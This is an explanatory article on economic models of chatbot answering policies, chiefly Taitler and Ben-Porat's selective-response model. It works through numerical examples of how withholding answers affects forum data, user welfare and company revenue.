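# How chatbots' answering policies affect future training data, user welfare and company revenue

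## How chatbots use public human content and draw people away from it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from text that people have written, and some of the most practical text comes from public forums where people answer each other's questions. When users ask a chatbot instead, they post fewer questions in public, which leaves the chatbot's company with less new material for training its next model. The company can partly control this through its answering policy, which sets which questions the chatbot answers and how fully. Since 2025, researchers have used economic models to work out when withholding some answers would make users better off and how it would affect the company's revenue.

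Suppose a programmer installs a new version of a software library (a package of ready-made code) and a function she relies on stops working. Hardly anyone has written about the new version yet. She can ask a chatbot or post her question on Stack Overflow, the largest public question-and-answer site for programmers.

If a programmer posts a question about a bug on a public site, other people ask for details in the comments, someone who has had the same bug explains the fix, readers vote on the answers, and she marks the one that worked. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, regard this record as especially valuable training data because the votes and her choice label the good answers. The next programmer with the same bug can find the page through a search engine, and a company that collects the site's content also gets the fix.

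If a programmer asks a chatbot about a bug, she may have a working answer within seconds, and nothing about the bug appears in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) stress in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* that the conversation stays with the company. The company may still be able to use it. Ben-Porat (2025) notes in *Strategic Content Creation*, a set of lecture slides, that users also produce data when they correct a tool's mistakes. Vincent and Pham (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* that coding agents, which run commands as well as talk, leave much richer records than an ordinary chat. But other programmers cannot read those records, and if the user has opted out of sharing, the company does not train on them either.

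### From one answer to the next model

During pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Forum posts can make up a sizeable part of this collection. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) report in *Good Question!* that Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, supplies about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used public training set.

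Retraining means training again on newer material, either by updating an existing model or by building a new one from scratch. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a model built from scratch.

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) page gives January 2026 for a model the company released on 9 June, so a library first released in March would be missing from its training data.

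A data feedback loop occurs when a deployed model changes what people write or post, and that material is used to train later models. In the programmer's case, the loop begins when the chatbot's answer replaces a visit to the forum. One lost visit matters little because most visitors never write anything, but most of those who do write start as visitors. Vincent argues in the December 2022 essay *The Paradox of Reuse Language Models Edition* that if one in every hundred people who search for a programming answer used to become a contributor, a tool that answers all hundred directly could bring that number to zero. Vincent and Pham cite a year-on-year drop of about 78 percent in new Stack Overflow questions by late 2025.

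The loss can also lead to further losses within the forum. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Wachs and colleagues gave randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow an anonymous upvote. Within four weeks, the people who had asked them were 12.9 percent more likely than the control group to answer somebody else's question. A substantial part of that effect came from visibility. Upvoted questions drew more answers, and getting an answer seems to have made askers more likely to help others. Fewer readers give fewer votes and answers, so a shrinking forum may recruit fewer helpers, although the experiment did not test this.

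When people post less, there is less fresh data for the next retraining. Old posts remain, so a model can still learn English grammar or the basics of a long-established programming language from the stock of human data, meaning the public human content accumulated so far. The shortage affects recent subjects, for which the stock starts at or near zero.

Weaker chatbot answers on those subjects would complete the feedback loop. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested how well current models write code for successive versions of software libraries. In old releases, models handled functions that change between versions almost as well as stable ones, but the gap was widest in the newest releases. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap of the models tested. The test does not establish that a lack of forum posts caused the decline. Recent versions have had less time to attract writing of any kind, and closeness to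 the models' cut-off dates did not explain the decline.

Chatbots can also search the web, so they can read about a new library without being retrained. This helps only if somebody has published the information and the model uses it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examined 195 failures in which the model had been given a description of the changed function. In 82 of them, it wrote code as though the description were absent. That is a share of failures rather than of all attempts, and one of the examples comes from GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind today's, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the best current systems make this mistake.

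This loop can correct itself as long as the forum is still worth going back to. If the chatbot's answers on a new library are bad, programmers will return to the forum, and their posts will supply the missing data. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model a forum that becomes less useful as people leave it. In their model, users can stay with an out-of-date chatbot because the emptied forum is no better.

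### Too little human text, and too much machine text

Scarcity and contamination are separate worries, though they are often discussed together. Scarcity arises when a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on a forum, so nobody writes the fix down in public. Contamination arises when somebody pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum and a later model trains on it, which can lead that model to repeat any error in the answer. Contamination can get worse while the number of posts holds steady, and posting can collapse on a forum that contains no machine-generated text.

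Model collapse, which falls under contamination, is the loss of accuracy or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Rare examples drop out, and *Dream machine* (2026) describes the output as drifting towards the average.

Model collapse and data scarcity also have different remedies. To limit model collapse, a company can try to keep machine text out of its training data. Google researchers, for example, began to watermark their translation system's output because they feared the system would learn from its own translations online. Filtering cannot make up for posts that people no longer write, but a chatbot that declines to answer may lead people to write more of them. Work on answering policies therefore deals mainly with scarcity. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's 2025 model, people on the forum write all new data, so the model's results on withholding answers do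 not bear directly on model collapse.

In 2023, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argued that machine text was a poor substitute for human text. If it were a full substitute, a shortage of human posts would hardly matter, because a company could generate what it lacked. How well machine text works as a substitute depends largely on whether anyone checks it. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review of the field, lists pruning wrong outputs before training on the rest as a possible solution. Generated code can be checked by running it, but an answer about an undocumented fault in a new library seems harder to check unless somebody has run into the fault.

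### Who gains and who loses

The programmer chooses whichever option serves her better. She has no reason to consider the strangers who would have found her post, so their loss is an external effect, meaning a harm or benefit to others that the person choosing does not take into account. The chatbot's maker bears part of the loss because its later models are worse without such posts, and so it might have its own reason to send her to the forum.

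In the economic models, welfare is the total benefit that users get from the chatbot and the forum across all periods. Revenue is what the chatbot's owner earns, and it depends on the user share, the fraction of users in a period who get their answer from the chatbot. A programmer who finds a good answer on the forum adds to welfare but not to revenue, so the interests of users and the company can conflict, even though both gain from a better chatbot later.

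To predict how many people use each option, both of the models by Taitler and Ben-Porat rely on logit choice, a rule by which people choose the better option more often but not always. Write *a* for the benefit a user expects from the chatbot, *f* for the benefit from the forum, and β for users' sensitivity to the difference. The fraction who turn to the chatbot is then

e^(β*a*) / (e^(β*a*) + e^(β*f*))

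If the two are equally good, the fraction choosing the chatbot is 50 percent, whatever the sensitivity β. If the chatbot is better by 0.1, the fraction is about 52 percent when β is 1 and 73 percent when β is 10. A small lead in quality can therefore draw many people away from the forum or very few, depending on β, and the forum gets less new data as more people leave.

The usual benchmark is a policy of always answering, under which the chatbot answers every user as well as it can. Under selective response, it deliberately leaves some questions unanswered, or answers them less well than it could, so that users turn to a human forum. In the programmer's case, the chatbot might reply that it has too little information about the new version, even if it could have offered a fair guess.

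### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than chatbots. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gave a talk on the problem. He wrote in the abstract, which is on Stanford's *Invited Speakers* page, that search engines had become "answer engines". His example was that someone who asked a search engine how long goats live would get the answer, 15 to 18 years, without needing to open an encyclopedia. He called the problem the "paradox of reuse". Wikipedia's content makes other services more useful, and those services then reduce the need to visit Wikipedia, where readers become editors and donors.

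McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, tested whether showing Wikipedia's content on Google's results page reduces visits to Wikipedia. They recruited 224 people online to look things up with Google, and for about half of them a browser extension silently removed the boxes and panels that displayed this content. Participants visited Wikipedia after 11.1 percent of the relevant searches with the panels in place, compared with 20.5 percent without them. The experiment is good evidence that direct answers caused the lost visits. It did not track later editing, and the "death spiral" that some feared, in which fewer visitors lead to fewer editors and then to worse content, remained a conjecture.

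*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses contamination formally. In each round, people add *m* new human-labelled examples to the internet, the current model adds *k* examples of its own, and a new model trains on everything so far. Suppose two thirds of the ambiguous pictures of health workers in the data are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor". A model that always picks the more likely label will label every new ambiguous picture "nurse" and skew the data further, whereas a model that assigns labels in the same proportions as its data will keep the balance unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto proved that if one round of training shifts the bias by at most δ, the total shift never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. This limit is 2δ with equal amounts of human and machine data, and 10δ with nine machine examples for each human one. They hold *m* fixed, so nobody in their model stops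 contributing, but the formula shows that a scarcity of human data would worsen contamination, because the limit rises as *m* falls.

Game-theoretic models, in which people or companies make choices in response to one another, followed in 2024. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models human creators competing for attention with an AI whose output improves with the total amount of human work. It finds that a stable balance between the two is possible. However, the AI follows a fixed formula and its owner makes no decisions, so the model cannot be used to determine what a good answering policy would be.

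Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, answers the question in his title with "likely to be no". A volunteer who sees a question can answer it or wait for someone else to do so. Once AI has dealt with the easy questions, the chance that another volunteer will pick up a remaining one falls, waiting becomes less attractive, and people take on harder questions than before. The result concerns how hard a question people will tackle, and it is easy to read too much into it. Gans's own equations imply that a given volunteer becomes less likely to answer. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and plausible values for the rest, an AI that handles every question with a personal cost below 0.1 raises the highest cost a volunteer will accept from 0.18 to 0.24, while the chance that the volunteer answers drops from 18 to 14 percent.[^]

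Gans names further limits: a forum funded by advertising may lose so much traffic that it closes, and people may resent giving free answers to commercial AI companies. His model also takes as given which questions the AI can answer, but this is uncertain for a new library.

The company became a decision-maker in Taitler and Ben-Porat's two models. In the 2024 model, it chooses when to retrain, and its most profitable schedule can leave users worse off than they would be with only the forum. In the 2025 model, it chooses what fraction of its users to answer.

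Models of this sort can show under what assumptions withholding answers raises welfare, revenue or both, but not whether those assumptions hold. Retraining experiments, in which researchers train a series of AI models partly or wholly on earlier models' output, can measure how much contamination a model tolerates and which mixtures of data prevent collapse. Researchers have to count posts to learn how far people have left the forums, and compare sites that chatbots could replace against sites they could not to estimate how much of the decline chatbots caused. Evidence on whether the missing posts matter to the companies has to come from their data deals, their disclosures about training, and tests of new models on new subjects.

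## A model of a chatbot that can leave questions unanswered

*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, which Taitler and Ben-Porat presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, models questions about a single new topic over a fixed number of rounds. The topic could be the library version that broke the programmer's code. One chatbot and one forum serve all the users, and every user has a question in every round. Before each round, the company retrains the chatbot on everything the forum has produced so far.

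For each round, the company sets a response level *x* between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of people coming to the chatbot who get an answer. An answering policy is a list of these levels, one per round, and always answering means setting *x* = 1 in every round.

### One round, step by step

The amount of human data on the topic, *D*, starts at zero because nobody has written about it yet. The chatbot's accuracy, *a*(*D*), lies between 0 and 1 and rises as *D* grows. The forum gives every user the same benefit *f*, also between 0 and 1, in every round.

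Users know how accurate the chatbot is and how often it answers, and they value a visit at *x* times *a*(*D*). For example, a visit to a chatbot that has accuracy 0.6 and answers half its visitors is worth 0.3 to them. Putting this value into the logit formula as the chatbot's benefit gives σ, the fraction of users who try the chatbot.

The chatbot answers a fraction *x* of these people, which makes the user share *p* = *x*σ. Everyone else posts on the forum, including the people the chatbot refused. One unit of data is the amount that all the users together would produce if they all posted in the same round, so the stock at the start of the next round is

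*D* + 1 − *p*

Welfare in a round is *p* · *a*(*D*) + (1 − *p*) · *f*, the benefit to users who got a chatbot answer plus the benefit to those on the forum. Revenue is a function of *p* that never falls as *p* rises. Taitler and Ben-Porat otherwise leave its shape open, so revenue can grow faster than the user share, as it might if a large user base attracted investors and business partners. Later rounds can count for less than earlier ones.

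### A three-round example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let accuracy be *a*(*D*) = 1 − e^(−*D*), user sensitivity β = 2 and forum quality *f* = 0.5.

In round one the chatbot has no data and its accuracy is 0. If it always answers, a fraction 1/(1 + e) of users, or about 0.27, choose it anyway. The other 0.73 post on the forum, which raises the chatbot's accuracy to 0.52 in round two. The chatbot is now slightly better than the forum and gets 0.51 of the users.

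If the chatbot answers no questions in round one, everybody posts. The stock reaches a full unit, accuracy in round two is 0.63, and the user share is 0.57. The table shows the results of both policies through the final round.

| Round | Always answering: data | Accuracy | User share | Silent in round one: data | Accuracy | User share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
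| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The lead in data shrinks from 0.27 units in round two to 0.21 in round three. A better chatbot draws more people away from the forum, so the policy that began by leaving questions unanswered now produces fewer new posts per round than always answering does. If that continued, the lead might eventually disappear or even reverse.

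### Why the lead never disappears

Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that, provided accuracy does not rise too steeply, lowering the response level in one round of any answering policy, with the other rounds unchanged, increases the stock of data in every later round. It also increases the user share in those rounds, except when the chatbot is silent under both the original and the changed policy, because the share is then zero under both.

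The proof starts with the round in which the policies differ. The stock of data at the start of that round is the same under both. A lower response level makes the chatbot less attractive, and the chatbot answers a smaller fraction of the people who come. Both effects reduce the user share, so more people post and the next round starts with more data.

From then on the response levels are the same again, and the question is how much of the lead the better chatbot gives back. Suppose the lead is a small amount *h*, and write *a*′(*D*) for the slope of the accuracy function, meaning the gain in accuracy per extra unit of data. The lead raises accuracy by *a*′(*D*)*h* and the value of a visit by *x* times that. Under the logit rule, the fraction trying the chatbot goes up by βσ(1 − σ) times the gain in value. The chatbot answers a fraction *x* of these extra visitors, so the user share rises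 by

β · *x*² · σ(1 − σ) · *a*′(*D*) · *h*

This is also the number of posts that the forum loses. Since *x* is at most 1, so is *x*². The product σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, which it reaches when users split evenly between chatbot and forum. The loss of posts is therefore at most (β/4) · *a*′(*D*) · *h*. If the slope *a*′(*D*) never exceeds 4/β, the loss is no larger than the lead *h*. The two could be equal only at the stock where users split evenly, so some of the lead always remains. The same argument applies to a larger lead, which is a sum of small ones.

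The next round therefore also starts with more data, and the same argument applies to every later round. More data makes the chatbot more accurate, which gives it a larger share in any round when it answers at all.

The theorem also implies that withholding answers reduces the total number of users the chatbot answers. Each round adds 1 − *p* to the stock, so after *T* rounds the stock equals *T* minus the sum of all the user shares, and a larger final stock means a smaller sum. In the three-round example, the shares add up to 1.38 if the chatbot always answers and 1.19 with the silent round. The later gains never make up for the answers withheld, however many rounds follow. A company that earned the same amount from every answered user would therefore always lose revenue by withholding, even when welfare rises, as it does in this example.

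### What the limit on accuracy rules out

The limit of 4/β prevents users from overreacting to a small improvement in the chatbot. If β is high and a little extra data makes the chatbot much more accurate, so many users can move to the chatbot after a silent round that the forum ends up with fewer posts than it would have had without that round.

For example, let β be 10 and forum quality 0.5, so the limit on the slope is 0.4. Suppose accuracy is 0.40 with no data, 0.45 with 0.73 units and 0.75 with a full unit. Accuracy then rises by 0.30 over the last 0.27 units, almost three times the limit. If the chatbot always answers, it gets 0.27 of the users in round one and 0.38 in round two, which leaves a stock of 1.35 units. If it answers nothing in round one, it gets 0.92 of the users in round two, so hardly anybody posts in that round and the stock is only 1.08 units.

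Whether real chatbots meet the condition is unknown. Accuracy on a new library, for example, could well jump once somebody posts the fix for its most common bug. Frequent retraining makes the condition easier to satisfy because it shortens each round. A unit of data is one round's worth of posts, so a shorter round makes each unit smaller and reduces the gain in accuracy per unit. Taitler and Ben-Porat say that all their results rely on the condition, and they leave relaxing it to future work.

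### Silence for four rounds out of ten

The main worked example has ten rounds, accuracy *a*(*D*) = 1 − e^(−0.3*D*), sensitivity 10 and forum quality 0.5. The slope of the accuracy function is at most 0.3, within the limit of 0.4. Revenue in a round is the square of the user share, and each round's revenue counts for 10 percent less than the previous round's. The chatbot is silent for the first four rounds and then answers everyone.

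The first silent round makes almost no difference, because users are so sensitive to quality that a chatbot with no data would get only 0.7 percent of them. The silent chatbot gives up users mainly in rounds three and four, when an always-answering chatbot would have had 35 and then 59 percent. In round five, the formerly silent chatbot has 88 percent of the users, compared with 71 percent under always answering. By round ten, the shares are 92 and 88 percent.

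Taitler and Ben-Porat report that revenue over the ten rounds is roughly 5 percent higher with the silent rounds than without them. Welfare rises from 5.73 to 6.20, a gain of about 8 percent. They give the gain as 7.6 percent, which is the difference divided by the higher total.

Nearly all of the welfare gain comes from more accurate answers after round four. The revenue gain depends on the assumption that revenue grows with the square of the chatbot's share, so a share of 0.8 earns four times as much as a share of 0.4. The chatbot answers fewer users overall, as the theorem requires, but it answers them in rounds when its share is high. If revenue were proportional to the share, the same four silent rounds would lower discounted revenue by about 15 percent.

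### Where refused users go

All these results concern an idealised market. In his 2025 slides, Ben-Porat labelled the work "Theory, TRL 1", the lowest level on the technology readiness scale, and added "Many limitations".

Taitler and Ben-Porat note that a programmer whose question the chatbot doesn't answer could post it on the forum or leave it unanswered. For simplicity, they assume that she posts it and gets the full benefit *f*, as if she had gone straight to the forum.

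Some evidence suggests that people go to forums when they have trouble with AI. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that about 35 percent of developers made some of their visits to the site because of AI-related issues. The survey was large, with 49,009 responses according to *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026). However, Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the finding. The 35 percent figure also covers visits rather than posts, and the same survey found that visitors' top-ranked activity was reading comments.

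Users whom the chatbot refuses to answer can also look elsewhere. In Stack Overflow's survey *Domain expertise still wanted* (March 2026), 58 percent of respondents used AI together with technical documentation and 50 percent used it together with Stack Overflow. A programmer who finds the fix in the documentation adds no data for the next retraining.

If only some refused users post, silence still produces extra data, but less of it. Suppose one in four posts in the three-round example and the rest give up. The stock after the silent round is then 0.80 instead of 1.00, and the user share in round two is 0.52 instead of 0.57. Always answering gives a share of 0.51, so silence loses most of its advantage. Welfare also falls, because the people who give up get no benefit from either source.

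The rule that the stock grows by 1 − *p* also implies that each chatbot answer removes exactly one forum post. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) casts doubt on this. It compares Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly with control communities. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in the first group rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the controls. The 95 percent confidence interval includes no change but excludes any fall larger than 3.4 percent. Posts may have held up because people ask chatbots many questions they would never have posted. Refusing to answer those questions would bring few posts back. Stack Overflow lost posts after the same launch, so the one-for-one rule may be more accurate for programming than for other subjects.

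### A forum that never changes

In the model, the forum is equally useful whether one user in ten goes there or all of them do, but a real forum's usefulness depends on who is there to answer. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, sorted Stack Overflow's users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT came out. "Producers" were users whose posts were at least 80 percent answers, and "consumers" were users whose posts were at least 80 percent questions. In the year after ChatGPT came out, producers posted fewer answers, and askers accepted a larger share of them. Consumers posted more answers, but askers accepted a smaller share.

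So the mix of people answering changed, but it is hard to tell whether the forum became better or worse for a typical asker. Easy questions may have moved to ChatGPT, which would change acceptance rates even if answerers were as good as before. The data end in November 2023, and comparing each group with its own earlier trend cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other changes at the time.

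A forum that improves when more people use it would strengthen the theorem's result on data but weaken its result on user share. Silence would send people to the forum, and as it improved more of them would stay and post, so the stock of data would grow even faster. But the chatbot would then be competing with a better forum. In the three-round example, its lead in round two disappears if the silent round raises forum quality from 0.50 to about 0.61. Above that level, silence leaves the company with more data but a smaller user share.

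In the opposite case, a company starts withholding answers after the forum has already emptied. Its users may then find few people left to help them, and questions without answers are poor training data. The model leaves out this risk because its forum gives each visitor the same *f* even after nearly everyone has left.

### What a post is worth to the company

In the model, every post adds to *D* at no cost to the company. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that real forums often sell their data, so a company might have to pay for posts that users wrote because its chatbot didn't answer them. They also note that if there were several chatbots on the market, users who were refused an answer might turn to a rival.

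In the model, conversations with the chatbot add nothing to *D*, although real users produce data when they correct a chatbot's mistakes. If an answered conversation were worth a fraction *c* of a forum post as training data, *D* would grow by 1 − (1 − *c*)*p* each round. Withholding answers would then bring in less extra data the closer *c* was to 1, and none at *c* = 1.

The formula also counts all posts equally, although they differ in what a model can learn from them. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) drops both this simplification and the assumption that the forum is passive. In its model, the company picks questions that its chatbot handles badly and submits a limited number to the forum in each round, and the forum decides which to publish. No user has to be refused an answer or write a post, so the company can gather data without losing the conversation.

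A simulation of this exchange used real questions from Stack Exchange and three small open models. It estimated how much a model could learn from a question by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the question's text, and the forum's interest by view counts. The questions a model could learn the most from were often not the ones that drew the most readers. Even so, when each side kept its valuations private, the company obtained 51 to 63 percent of the learning value it could have had under full disclosure, and the forum obtained 58 to 70 percent of the views it could have had.

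Nobody posted or answered anything in these simulations, and a question can have high perplexity just because it is badly written. The mismatch between the two measures still matters for selective response, because when the chatbot refuses to answer, whole groups of users go to the forum with whatever they wanted to ask, and many of their questions may add little information the chatbot lacks.

### Refusing some users but not others

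Response levels between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret than silence. Taitler and Ben-Porat use *x* for several kinds of behaviour, including refusing some users and giving everyone a worse answer. In the formulas, *x* lowers both the value that users expect from a visit and the number of visitors who get an answer. The welfare formula gives visitors who get an answer the full accuracy *a*(*D*).

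This matches neither behaviour exactly. With accuracy 0.6, forum quality 0.5, sensitivity 2 and a response level of 0.5, the model's formulas give a user share of 0.20. If the chatbot instead answered everybody half as well as it could, the share would be 0.40.

If the chatbot refused half its visitors at random, the formula for user choice would undervalue a visit, because it counts a refusal as zero even though a refused user goes on to the forum and gets *f*. Users who knew this would value a visit at *xa*(*D*) + (1 − *x*)*f*, which is 0.55 here, and the share would be 0.26.

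For a weak chatbot, the difference can reverse the theorem's first step. Suppose accuracy is 0, forum quality is 0.5 and sensitivity is 10. A chatbot that answers everyone gets 0.7 percent of users. If it refuses 70 percent of its visitors, and they know they can then go to the forum without losing anything, trying it becomes much less risky. More people try it, the share of users who end up with a worthless answer rises to about 5 percent, and the forum receives fewer posts than if the chatbot answered everyone.

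Complete silence avoids these problems, because at *x* = 0 nobody gets an answer from the chatbot and everyone posts. The three-round and ten-round examples use only silence and full answering, so their figures do not depend on how one interprets a partial response. Ignoring the levels in between seems to lose little. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that a partial level can earn more than any mixture of silent and fully answering rounds, but in their example the advantage is about 0.000008 on total revenue of roughly 0.74. That example also has a sensitivity of 41 and an accuracy function well above the 4/β limit, so it lies outside the conditions of their theorem.

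## When withholding answers helps users, the company or both

As long as accuracy does not rise too steeply, withholding answers gives the chatbot more data in later rounds. Whether users benefit and whether the company earns more depend on other parts of the model. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) uses three examples to prove that withholding can leave both better off than always answering, help users but reduce the company's revenue, or raise revenue but hurt users.

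### Welfare and revenue in the three-round example

In the three-round example, forum quality *f* is 0.5, user sensitivity β is 2, and the chatbot either always answers or stays silent in round one. Welfare in a round can be written as

*f* + *p* · (*a* − *f*)

where *p* is the user share and *a* the chatbot's accuracy. Each chatbot answer therefore adds to welfare if the chatbot is better than the forum and subtracts from it if the chatbot is worse.

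| | Always answering | Silent in round one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in round 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | +0.13 |
| Welfare in round 2 | 0.51 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| Welfare in round 3 | 0.62 | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| Total welfare | 1.50 | 1.74 | +16% |
| Revenue if proportional to user share | 1.38 | 1.19 | −13% |
| Revenue if proportional to the square of user share | 0.69 | 0.71 | +3% |

More than half of the welfare gain comes in round one. A chatbot with no data would give 27 percent of users a worthless answer, but if it doesn't answer, those users go to the forum instead. The rest of the gain comes from better answers in rounds two and three.

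If revenue is proportional to the user share, withholding answers always loses the company money. If revenue is proportional to the square of the share, the round without answers costs the company only 0.07, and it gains 0.09 later. Withholding makes no difference to total revenue if revenue grows with roughly the 1.8th power of the share.

Users gain equally in both cases, so whether the company's interests match theirs depends on the shape of its revenue function. A company that charges per answer, or shows an advertisement with each one, would have revenue roughly proportional to the number of answers and no reason to withhold any.

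Even a company with squared revenue would not choose exactly what is best for users. A second silent round would raise welfare slightly further, to 1.75, because the chatbot would be much better in round three, but it would cut squared revenue to 0.46.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) compares advertising with subscriptions and finds that the design that maximises revenue also maximises welfare, except where the options differ little in revenue. However, its welfare measure adds the company's payoff to users' benefit and caps that benefit, so a large enough difference in revenue determines which design is best on both measures. Taitler and Ben-Porat leave revenue out of welfare, and in their model the two can conflict however much money is at stake.

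### What produces each outcome

Withholding answers helps both users and the company in the ten-round example. Revenue in this example grows with the square of the share, so the company earns more from the high shares after round four than it loses in the four silent rounds.

Withholding answers helps users and hurts the company when the forum is good and revenue is proportional to the chatbot's share of users. Taitler and Ben-Porat give an example with five rounds, a forum of quality 0.7 and a chatbot that learns slowly. A chatbot that always answers reaches an accuracy of only 0.68 by the last round, so every answer it gives is worse than what the user would have found on the forum. Always answering yields user welfare of 3.21 and revenue of 1.60, while never answering yields welfare of 3.50 and no revenue.

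Never answering is an extreme policy, and it is not the best one for users. If the chatbot in this case instead withheld answers for four rounds and answered everyone in the fifth, its accuracy would reach 0.80 and user welfare would be 3.56. Revenue would be 0.57, still far below what the company earns by always answering.

Withholding answers helps the company but hurts users when the forum is poor and the company earns money only at a very high share. In this example, the forum's quality is 0.1, and the company earns nothing in a round unless its share reaches 89 percent. A chatbot that always answers reaches at most 76 percent in the five rounds, but one that stays silent for the first four collects enough data to reach 89 percent in the fifth.

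This leaves users with a bad forum for four rounds, although the chatbot could have served them better from round two. Their welfare in the final round nearly doubles, from 0.38 to 0.72, but total welfare falls from 1.18 to 1.12.

### When a better chatbot lowers welfare

If the chatbot is worse than the forum, withholding an answer raises users' welfare in that round. The effect in later rounds is less clear, because withholding produces extra data that improves the chatbot, and a better chatbot can make users worse off.

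Suppose the chatbot answers everyone and its accuracy rises by a small amount Δ. The fraction σ who already use it gain Δ each. The improvement also draws a further βσ(1 − σ)Δ of users away from the forum, and if the forum is still better, each of them loses *f* − *a*. Their combined loss exceeds the existing users' gain when

β(1 − σ)(*f* − *a*) > 1

Write *z* for β(*f* − *a*), the forum's lead multiplied by users' sensitivity. Under the logit rule, 1 − σ equals 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so the condition becomes *z* > 1 + e^(−*z*). The two sides are equal when *z* is about 1.28. A small improvement in the chatbot therefore lowers welfare whenever its accuracy is below

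*f* − 1.28/β

For example, if forum quality is 0.5 and sensitivity is 10, the threshold is 0.37. When accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the chatbot's share rises from 5 to 12 percent and welfare in the round falls from 0.486 to 0.476. Accuracy gains beyond 0.37 raise welfare, but it stays below 0.5 until the chatbot is as good as the forum.

The chatbot lowers welfare by at most 0.28/β compared with the forum alone, or 0.028 in this example. This largest loss occurs at the threshold, where the chatbot has about 22 percent of users whatever the values of *f* and β. In the three-round example, where β is 2, the threshold is −0.14. Accuracy cannot be negative, so a better chatbot always raises welfare in that example.

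Taitler and Ben-Porat state the result with two thresholds because they let the chatbot answer only some of its visitors. More data raises welfare in a round if the value of a visit is above the upper threshold, derived here, and reduces it if the value is below the lower one. They prove that a lower threshold exists but have no formula for it. In a round when the chatbot answers everyone, the two thresholds are equal.

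### How large the losses can be

The "price of always answering" is the highest total welfare or revenue that any policy can achieve, divided by the total when the chatbot always answers. Taitler and Ben-Porat calculate it separately for welfare and revenue.

In some constructed cases, staying silent can bring user welfare as close as one likes to twice what it would be if the chatbot answered. The forum in these cases offers little benefit and the chatbot almost none, but users respond so weakly to the difference that they split almost evenly between the two. About half of them therefore get almost nothing when the chatbot answers, whereas all of them get the forum's benefit when it stays silent.

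Withholding answers can more than double total welfare. Suppose a chatbot is useless until it has about eight units of data, its accuracy then climbs to 0.9 at nine units, forum quality is 0.01 and sensitivity is 1. Over ten rounds, a chatbot that always answers collects fewer than five units and never becomes useful, so total welfare is about 0.05. A chatbot that stays silent for nine rounds has nine units for the tenth, and total welfare is about 0.73, more than fourteen times as much. This example satisfies the limit on how steeply accuracy can rise, and the ratio grows without bound as forum quality approaches zero.

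The revenue lost by always answering also has no upper limit. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's ten-round example, a chatbot that always answers never reaches more than 61 percent of users, while one that stays silent until the last round reaches 71 percent. If revenue is close to zero at 61 percent and substantial at 71 percent, the second chatbot can earn any multiple of the first's ten-round total in that one round, depending on how sharply revenue rises between the two shares.

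A company that pursues such a jump in revenue can greatly harm users. Taitler and Ben-Porat describe a chatbot that would slowly become far better than a poor forum. The company earns money only if its share of users reaches a certain level, which it can achieve by withholding answers in every round but the last. Under the policy that earns the company the most, users' total welfare never exceeds 2, however many rounds there are, whereas it would keep growing with the number of rounds if the chatbot always answered.

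These constructions show what is possible in the model and are not estimates for any real product. Taitler and Ben-Porat also ran 50-round simulations in which the company chose only how long to stay silent at the start. The revenue advantage over always answering was larger when revenue rose more steeply with the share and when the company gave more weight to later rounds.

User sensitivity (β) had opposing effects in the simulations. If β is zero, half of users try the chatbot whatever its quality, so better data attracts no additional users and silence can only reduce revenue. If β is very high, almost everyone already uses the forum while it is better, so silence adds little. Taitler and Ben-Porat write that at β = 0 silence would also lower welfare. By their own formula, however, silence raises welfare from (*a* + *f*)/2 to *f* in any round in which the chatbot is worse than the forum.

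### Finding the most profitable policy

If a company answers nobody until its chatbot is good enough and everybody after that, it can lose revenue unnecessarily, because answering nobody for a whole round can produce more data than the company needs.

Suppose the company in the three-round example earns revenue equal to its user share each round, plus a bonus of 0.2 in any round when the share reaches 62 percent. If the chatbot always answers, the company earns 1.38 and no bonus, because the share in round three is only 60 percent. If the chatbot stays silent in round one, that share rises to 63 percent and the company earns 1.39, including the bonus. If it instead answers 31 percent of its visitors in round one, the share in round three is just over 62 percent. The company still gets the bonus and earns 1.45, more than it would from any combination of fully silent and fully answering rounds.

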